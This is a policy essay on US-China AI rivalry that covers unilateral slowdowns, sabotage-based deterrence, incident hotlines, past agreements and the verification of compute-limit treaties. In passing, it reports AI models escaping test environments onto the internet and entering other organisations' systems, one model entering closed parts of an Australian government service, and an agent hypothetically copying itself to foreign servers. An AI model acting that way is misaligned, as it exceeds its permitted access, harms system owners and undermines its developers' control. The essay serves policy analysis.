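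An early pause avoids this problem, because researchers spend the time learning about safety while models are less dangerous. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by nearly two thirds. A 12-month pause by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27%, and a pause of the same length by the leader alone does almost as well. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer.

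These results depend on Gan's assumption that the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes, perhaps because its AI can protect against the other country's. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until it finishes too, the benefits of slowing down mostly disappear. Even a two-year pause by both countries then leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, compared with 7% under the original assumption. An American slowdown would therefore help much less if the United States couldn't protect itself against a later Chinese accident.

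Gan also estimates how much a leader gains by holding its rival back. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as chip controls might do, extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving diffusion, for example through better security against copying, extends it to 14.9. If the leader uses the added time to pause for longer, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29% to 24% in the first case and to 18% in the second. The added 1.5 or 2.9 months is small compared with the extra year or two that Amodei wants, although controls that had already worked for several years would also have made the initial lead larger.

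### The danger of a large lead

A rival may see a very large lead as a reason to attack, even though the leader may want the largest lead it can get. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they could move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before its advantage became permanent.

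*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines what could happen if another country believes the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and might use it to destroy that country's government or independence. The paper calls this kind of attack "trampling". A government that expected to be trampled might accept even a serious risk of nuclear war to prevent it.

The belief can be dangerous even if it is wrong. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will make such an advantage possible, since the United States would also have to protect itself against nuclear retaliation. Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is, and Patell and Guest place Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who think it most likely.

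Patell and Guest want the United States to show that it wouldn't trample other countries even if it could. A country could practise this kind of restraint without slowing down, and vice versa. They argue that such restraint would serve American interests, because even a war that the United States won could be extremely damaging to it. In the Cold War, the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning a war.

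A promise alone may not be enough. Suppose that by breaking it the United States would lose 10 units of value in reputation and gain 100 from dominating its rivals. An aggressive government would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough and then break it. Today's penalties may also look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and more powerful. And a president who means to keep the promise can't be sure that the next president will.

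Patell and Guest therefore also look for ways to make trampling difficult or impossible. Their options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how a model should behave, changing who in government can use powerful systems, and reforming war powers. They think such measures probably wouldn't fully reassure Beijing if it were certain that the United States wanted to dominate China and would soon be able to.

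Real governments are less certain, so reassurance has less to achieve, and even partial trust could prevent a war. As a hypothetical example, suppose Beijing sees a 50% chance that AI can give a country a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and an 80% chance that Washington would use it to trample China. Multiplied together, these give a 20% chance that China gets trampled. If reassurance lowered only the last figure, to 40%, the total would fall to 10%, which might be low enough to make attacking look foolish to Beijing.

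### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. The paper relies more on the threat of sabotage than on trust. It calls this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin by spying on the rival's project. It could then secretly damage training runs, launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort bomb them.

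If every government expected this response, none would gain much by rushing ahead. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought that states already had much of this power. To make its use more predictable, they proposed that governments make clear in advance how they might respond, build data centres away from cities, and be more open about their projects.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has several weaknesses:

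- **Detection.** A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a state could miss a breakthrough in software or mistake ordinary research for an attempt at dominance.
- **Recovery.** Sabotage may only cause a delay, because a developer can restore saved copies of a model or spread its training over several sites. Bombing a data centre doesn't erase what researchers have learned.
- **Timing.** Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, so each side can afford to wait. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, which rewards a government for acting early and on poor information.

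The worry about escalation to missile strikes makes the problem of timing worse. Supporters can reply that the largest data centres are hard to hide, and that a threat doesn't have to be certain to discourage a reckless project. Hendrycks and a colleague also wrote that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that the pair didn't consider whether a leading country could deliberately build such trust.

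The threat of sabotage may help by making governments hesitate. But sabotage is a poor substitute for an agreement to slow AI down, because it depends on frightened governments correctly judging when to attack.

### How large and how secure a lead must be

Some supporters of a slowdown think no realistic lead would be long enough. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years. The project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing.

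The arguments therefore require very different leads:

| Argument | Size of lead required | Security required |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's slowdown | As long as the delay, so one to two years | China can't close the gap with smuggled chips or copied models |
| Gan's 12-month pause | About six months | The follower has far less compute and depends on the leader for most of its progress |
| Parrack's slowdown | A few months in models and about nine times the compute | Chip controls hold and companies keep spies out |
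| Lifland's case for an agreement | Many years if the United States acts alone, so no realistic lead is enough | Better security can't make up for the missing years |
| The warning about preventive attack | Too small to look like a path to domination | The rival can see enough to be reassured |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Never decisive | Data centres remain open to attack |

On current estimates, the United States could probably slow down alone for several months without losing its lead, and perhaps for a year if Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, but it could not safely count on more time than that.

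Theft could suddenly eliminate even that much room to slow down. Parrack warns that American labs aren't on course to keep out a determined state, and that a rival who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can catch up without doing the research. A slowdown would give the labs time to improve their security. But keeping Chinese spies out would also leave China knowing less about what the United States is building, and a frightened government may then assume the worst. A leading country that wants to protect its models without alarming its rival therefore has to show what it is doing in some other way.

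## What rivals have agreed so far

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious accidents, and to keep humans in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither has agreed to develop AI more slowly or to let the other examine its unreleased models. Larger groups of countries have signed longer documents, but these don't limit the speed of development either.

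### One meeting in Geneva and one sentence in Lima

In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and exchanged views on the risks. The Americans also complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. The officials issued no joint statement and didn't meet again before Biden left office.

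The talks may still have helped the two leaders reach their first real agreement on AI. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had jointly promised this in 2022, so China's commitment was the new part.

The Lima statement isn't a treaty, and neither country can check whether the other complies. An inspector can count missiles but would struggle to find out which software advises the people who launch them. The promise is still believable because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war, but for the same reason, neither country gives up much by making it. It also covers only the final decision, so AI could still detect an apparent attack and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to act on that advice would formally remain in control.

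### A channel for accidents

Under Trump, the AI talks became part of the trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that during a round of trade talks in September 2026, the two governments held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue. Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed to establish a formal AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh.

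The two governments describe this short agreement differently. The White House calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says both leaders agreed to use that term (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's list uses only the term "AI". Since Washington now uses "SI" for AI in general, the name doesn't show that the two countries have agreed to discuss AI that far exceeds human abilities.

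Neither government has publicly said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. An AI agent that shut down a power station would clearly qualify, but one that copied itself to rented servers in a third country might not, even though that could be stronger evidence that its developers had lost control.

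Two months later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the channel or what the recipient of a warning should do.

A government also can't warn others about an incident it hasn't heard of. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service that were closed to the public. The Australian government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age. If news of an incident takes three months to reach an American ally, a line to Beijing won't carry prompt warnings. California's 2025 law gives developers 24 hours to report a critical safety incident if people are in imminent danger, and otherwise 15 days, which would be far too slow if an AI agent were still breaking into computers.

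Some people close to the Chinese government want a stricter system. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, said in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that China and the United States should first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They should then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a country that fails to report one. The last point goes further than anything American officials have proposed in public. Yuyuan Tantian isn't a negotiator, though. It also wanted more countries to have a voice in AI governance, which Washington is likely to resist. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported the new dialogue but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

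### Shenzhen and the missing November dialogue

In his speech of 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader agenda than the September texts did. He expected the two countries to share methods of testing models and good practices for keeping human judgement "firmly in command of this technology", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither topic, as EconoTimes points out, so these were American expectations.

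Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) words the phrase slightly differently and adds that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke against global AI rules the same day.

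The most specific result came from a television interview on 20 November, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. He then said that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes all three versions.

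A rule that humans must be "involved" in military decisions would permit very different things depending on which decisions it covers. If it covers every decision, a drone can't choose its own target. If it covers only the launch of major operations, a general could order an attack and leave thousands of drones to choose their targets. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi agreed on for nuclear weapons, since an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds is involved.

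Voice of America reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. More than a week later, neither side had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Earlier, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not. Until Beijing publishes its own version, it's safer to treat the Shenzhen understanding as an American description of a conversation than as an agreement.

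It is unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place. In September, Bessent said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI's risks and the communication channel (*美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026)). On 12 November, Shi and Liu (2026) reported in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* that Bessent had said the two countries were still establishing the dialogue. Five days after the leaders met, a caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date for the next session.

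There is no public sign that a separate session took place by the end of the month. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen, and whatever their officials discussed alongside it, most likely took its place. That would leave September's trade talks as the only session a government has publicly confirmed. It would be a slow start for a dialogue that China had called an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

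### Four summits with more signatures and fewer promises

Larger groups of countries began signing AI declarations in November 2023, when the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to study the risks together. The declaration set no limits, but it led to an international scientific report on AI safety, and Britain and the United States set up government bodies to test models. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help test models before release.

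The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the closest thing to a limit. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. Each company set its own levels and judged whether it had reached them, so each decided how strict its promise was. China attended the summit but didn't sign the governments' statement, in which 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on common risk thresholds.

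By the end of 2025, the evaluator METR had counted twelve companies with published safety policies, none of them Chinese. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had signed separate commitments in December 2024 to set up safety teams and test their models. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to stop if it couldn't make a model safe enough, citing its competitors. The companies had made the same kind of promise in Seoul, and because the promise was voluntary, nobody had the power to hold Anthropic to it.

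At the Paris summit of February 2025, the hosts paid less attention to catastrophic risks. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement in favour of open, inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. The Trump administration wanted less regulation, while the British government said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security.

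India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries signed its declaration, this time including both the United States and China. They endorsed secure and trustworthy AI and several voluntary projects, such as sharing AI tools with poorer countries. The United States could sign easily because the declaration did not require it to do anything.

Over these four summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled while the promises about dangerous models nearly disappeared. One reason is that most countries have no frontier developers and care more about getting access to AI than about restraining it. Their governments can reasonably ask for access, but a summit meant to satisfy all of them is a poor place to negotiate limits on a handful of American and Chinese companies.

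### The United Nations and the Paris Call

The United Nations has the widest membership, and the United States and China have both used it when it suited them. In 2024 China supported an American General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States supported a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build and use AI.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research on civilian AI without recommending policies, and governments discuss its findings at the dialogue. The panel resembles the UN's climate panel, which has helped governments agree on the facts about warming but can't make anyone cut emissions. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list of panel members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

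A shared view of the facts could affect an AI race, because a government that thinks the danger is small is unlikely to hold back. A panel that the United States opposes will find it harder to produce a view Washington accepts, and it has no power to inspect the unreleased models that could provide the best evidence.

On 9 November 2026 France persuaded five other countries, including Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, to join it in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. The Call may help the companies that signed warn each other, but it can't do much about competition between the United States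 and China.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to spend no more than a year developing a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight. Al Jazeera's report on the appeal doesn't name any government that had agreed. At the UN in September, Trump attacked international oversight, so the United States is unlikely to take part on those terms.

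The only legally binding treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU have signed it, but it binds only those that ratify it. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets countries exempt national security activities. China hasn't signed, and its signature would hardly affect the AI race.

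### Companies that accepted audits

The agreement with the most detailed safety procedures is between American companies and their own president. On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI all put their names to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

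1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that someone acts on the findings.

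This is how banks and accountants usually organise controls, and it can catch careless mistakes. But an auditor can confirm that a company monitors its models properly without establishing that the next model is safe to build. The accord doesn't require anyone to stop or slow down after a bad report. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all promised more in Seoul, where they said they would not develop some models at all.

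The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" and the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety. The clearest follow-up was the decision by Anthropic and OpenAI to give outside evaluators more access that autumn, though they also had other reasons for it.

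None of the agreements in the table is legally binding.

| Agreement | Who joined | What they accepted | Who checks | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Joint study of serious risks | Nobody | A scientific report and government testing bodies |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | US, China | Nothing | Nobody | No second round under Biden |
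| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, one of them Chinese | No models above a risk level the company chooses | Each company | Twelve published policies by the end of 2025; Anthropic later loosened its own |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | US, China | Human control over nuclear use | Nobody | No published rules for carrying it out |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Nobody | The next summit |
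| UN panel and dialogue, August 2025 | UN members, with US opposition to the panel | Yearly reports and discussion | Experts study published evidence | Guterres's appeal for a stronger framework |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Voluntary projects | Nobody | No limits on frontier AI |
| Incident channel and dialogue, September 2026 | US, China | Warnings of incidents, with no agreed definition | Nobody | Talks in Shenzhen, but no known separate session in November |
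| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | Internal controls and audits | Outside auditors and board committees | More access for evaluators at two companies |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | Nobody | Too early to say |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | US, China, by Bessent's account | Humans involved in military decisions | Nobody | No written text |

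### What a hotline can and can't do

Several commentators have compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", which was actually a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, urgent messages between the two capitals took hours to arrive, and one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took nearly twelve. The two governments agreed to install the link in June 1963. They chose written messages because leaders can misunderstand each other when they speak, especially through interpreters.

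The hotline had its first serious test in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft to help it. President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't think the United States was entering the war. The message removed one way an accident could have become a much larger conflict, although it didn't limit any weapons and both countries went on building missiles for years.

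An AI incident could cause the same kind of confusion. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no shared understanding of how to respond to one. Either could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

A simple calculation shows how much the missing criteria matter. Suppose an American AI agent disables part of China's power grid, and Beijing at first thinks an attack and an accident are equally likely. Suppose also that Washington would report a real accident 90% of the time, and would disguise an attack as an accident 30% of the time. If a warning arrives, the probability of an attack falls from 50% to

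(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 25%

If no warning arrives, it rises to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 87.5%

So a working channel makes silence more alarming. This is dangerous if American officials are silent only because the company hasn't told them yet, or because they didn't think the event counted as an incident. The numbers are invented, but any channel that officials usually use honestly will have this effect.

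The United States and the Soviet Union reduced this problem in 1971 with a separate agreement to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They also had to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems if these could create such a risk. This agreement is a better model for the AI channel than the original hotline because officials knew in advance what they had to report.

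A line for AI incidents also needs someone to answer it. The United States and China already have lines for political and military crises, but China has sometimes left them unused. After an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter jet in April 2001, American officials had trouble reaching anyone in Beijing. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Chinese leaders may want to decide on a position before they talk, or may think that an easy way out of a crisis would encourage the Americans to take more risks near China. An AI line will have the same problem unless the two governments staff it with technical experts who can exchange facts without waiting for political approval. At the September summit, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as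 soon as possible", which might help with the existing lines.

### Rules of the road

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for how American and Soviet captains should behave, which made dangerous encounters less common. Officers from the two navies also met every year to review incidents. They kept meeting after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, when most other cooperation had broken down, partly because the meetings were dull, professional and out of the public eye.

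The agreement worked without inspectors because both crews could see what happened at sea. If a Soviet destroyer came too close to an American carrier, the Americans knew at once and could photograph it and complain at the next meeting. Many AI accidents are visible only to the company that had them. A rule about AI would therefore work best if breaking it affected somebody outside the company.

Hacking during safety tests would be a suitable subject for an agreement. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have had similar incidents. The United States and China could agree that developers must run such tests on machines without an internet connection. The owner of a hacked system might notice a violation, and the rule would slow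 neither side much. Nobody has publicly proposed it as part of the dialogue, but it resembles the 1972 agreement much more than a channel that operates only after something has gone wrong does.

Even a good rule of this kind wouldn't limit the race itself. The 1972 agreement didn't limit how many ships either superpower could build, and it may have made it easier for their navies to keep operating close together. AI developers could respond in the same way. If accidents become less likely to cause an international crisis, governments have one less reason to slow down. Preventing such crises is still worthwhile, because they could lead to war. But a government can't count the incident channel as a step towards restraint just because it makes the rivalry safer.

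### Do small steps lead to larger ones?

Supporters of small steps think officials learn to work together by solving minor problems. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said of the September summit that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make stability "more durable and institutionalized" than personal diplomacy between the two leaders (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder even this.

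An incident channel could also produce evidence. Wallstreetcn's article argues that nobody can understand how the risks develop without a record of cases, which depends on reports. This seems to me the best argument for the channel, because reports of accidents could convince an unworried government that loss of control is a real danger. Admitting to an embarrassing accident also shows a rival more good faith than another promise would. But honest reporting reveals something about a model's abilities, so each side will be tempted to hide the incidents that would teach the other the most.

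The Cold War gives this view some support, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear tests less than two months after they agreed on the hotline. But the hotline probably didn't cause the treaty, because the two governments had been negotiating about tests since 1958 and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them into taking both steps.

Sceptics fear that small agreements take the place of real limits, because leaders get a ceremony and a headline and public pressure fades. The White House Accord is the best example so far, and anyone who now asks for a limit has to explain why it isn't enough. The accord came 17 days after Amodei called for a slowdown, during a series of AI accidents, and Basu writes that it "formalizes industry self-regulation" as Washington's response. On the day he signed it, Trump also promised not to "stifle" the technology.

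The accord could only have replaced a limit if one had otherwise been possible, though, and Trump had opposed limits on speed before the companies signed anything. It didn't end the argument either, since Amodei asked for legal limits on AI's self-improvement in November and the accord's text leaves room for laws. The summits are a better example of displacement. Over two years, governments shifted their attention from catastrophic risk to access and investment, and their last two meetings produced little on frontier AI.

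If small steps do build trust, each agreement should be more specific than the one before. The United States and China have made some progress of this kind, moving from a meeting without a statement to one sentence about nuclear weapons, and then to a channel with a stated purpose. The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the Lima statement, but it is less precise and exists only in Bessent's account, so it is hard to count as a further step. Abiri suggests in Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would be the first topic on which an agreement could make a company delay a release.

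Trump and Xi both intend to attend the G20 summit in Florida in December, where they could at least decide what counts as an incident and who would take a call about one.

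## Whether a limit on speed could be checked and kept

No AI agreement so far limits how fast anyone may develop models, so no government has had to check such a limit. But governments have checked limits on weapons since the 1970s, with very uneven results.

### Missiles, germs and spies

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missiles without letting in inspectors. They relied on satellites, which could show silos and submarines but not missiles in a warehouse, so the negotiators limited launchers. Both governments promised not to hide launchers or interfere with each other's satellites.

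Later treaties covered things satellites couldn't see. After the two countries banned medium-range land-based missiles in 1987, American inspectors lived for years beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah. New START, which took effect in 2011, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. A laboratory that makes weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines, and the Soviet Union wouldn't accept foreign inspectors. It signed the convention and then secretly ran a germ-weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Negotiators later drafted a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials said it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and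 drug companies.

In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that this kind of worry explains why arms control is rare. A state has to be open enough to show that it is complying, but the same openness can help a rival attack it. In 1963, for example, the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests. The Soviet Union, which suspected the inspectors would spy, offered two or three. The treaty they signed that year banned tests everywhere except underground.

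The same problem arises with AI. Inspectors learn where to aim a missile when they count chips, and they learn a company's best ideas when they read its training code. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this trade-off as a main challenge, along with the difficulty of proving a negative, since a country can show inspectors what every known data centre is doing but can't easily show that it has no others.

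AI software, like germs, is hard to monitor because it is small and easy to copy. Chips are easier to monitor, as missiles are. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that compute is measurable and that only a few companies have enough of it for frontier work. The two most detailed proposals for limiting AI therefore both start with chips.

### A draft treaty to halt AI

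The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants to stop progress towards superintelligence until somebody knows how to make it safe, which might take decades. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the proposed treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council.

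The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and the coalition would monitor the training. Below 10²², they would not need approval. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a new model on that scale would be illegal, but people could keep using R1 and other existing models.

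To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Monitors would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored data centre.

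A rough calculation shows why the limit on chips fits the limits on training. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get about 40% of that. Sixteen of them would need 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. But a hundred such clusters would reach 10²⁴ in 18 days if they could work together perfectly over the internet. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make the treaty harder to check, such as work on training across scattered chips. It restricts research that leads towards superintelligence as well.

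Each government would have to stop forbidden work on its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to join, attracted by security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and propose economic sanctions on those that don't. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further. It requires members to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" against AI development in countries that stay out. The phrase leaves a lot of room for disagreement about the use of force.

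### Telling training from ordinary use

The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models, so inspectors must be able to tell whether a data centre is training a new model or answering questions with an old one. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that knowing how much computing a data centre does is not enough to rule out secret development.

One method is to limit how fast the chips can exchange data. During training, thousands of chips constantly send each other updates to the model. If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes one byte, a full update is a terabyte. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack of chips would take more than a day to send it, but could still send text answers easily. Developers could compress the updates or send them less often, so the limit would slow training but not prevent it.

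Another method is to check random samples of the work. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe how to do this:

1. Devices on every wire into and out of the data centre compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of all the data that passes.
2. An auditor later picks some fingerprints and asks for the data behind them. The operator can't substitute other data, because its fingerprint wouldn't match.
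3. A secure facility checks the data without showing the auditor any secrets.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes re-running a random sample of a developer's AI work on computers isolated from any network. If an approved model produced an answer, the same model will produce it again from the same input. Auditors need to re-run only a small share of the work. If they check one answer in a million, a developer that fakes three million answers has only a 5% chance of getting away with it.

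These methods can partly avoid Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because the auditor learns only whether the operator followed the rules. But they don't hide the data centre's location, and none is ready to resist a determined government.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit run by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. They present the plan as a story in which the United States makes good decisions and China does what it realistically would.

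In the story, the two countries make a deal in 2029. Both publicly declare their data centres and stop training new models while they negotiate the details. They then resume training under a capability limit that they raise together. In 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, they pause and use those systems to help make superintelligence safe. They go beyond that level in 2040.

The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, describes the checks in *Introducing Plan A*. American and Chinese inspectors would jointly watch the factories that make AI chips and trace existing chips through customer records. All chips would go to licensed data centres that the other side could audit. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the monitoring would cost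 less than $10 billion at first and then add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

Plan A would treat company secrets very differently from the sampling methods, by requiring companies to publish their algorithms and let outsiders examine their models, though not to release the weights. Inspectors would then have far fewer secrets to steal. But the Chinese scholar Cai Cuihong, whose own proposals are more modest, ruled out audits of training data and core engineering, and American companies would probably object just as strongly.

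*A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes an unusual punishment for breaking the deal. Each country would build its new data centres where the rival's army could easily reach them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own chips to keep the other from capturing them. This is meant to leave neither side with the extra computing power it built up under the deal. But in a crisis the arrangement could reward a surprise attack, since a government that moved fast enough might capture its rival's chips.

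Kokotajlo estimates a 5% to 20% chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it, and about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do.

### An agreement that gets harder to keep

The earlier section on unilateral slowdowns used Gan's model of how fast a follower catches up with a leader that has halted. Gan also asks how long two rivals would keep an agreement to pause. During the pause, neither makes its models more capable, but both keep adding compute and doing safety research. Either could break out, meaning secretly resume development.

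Gan gives the possible outcomes these values for each country:

- 2.5 if both keep the agreement.
- 3.2 for a breakout that the rival doesn't answer in time, and 0.6 for the rival.
- 1.0 if both race.

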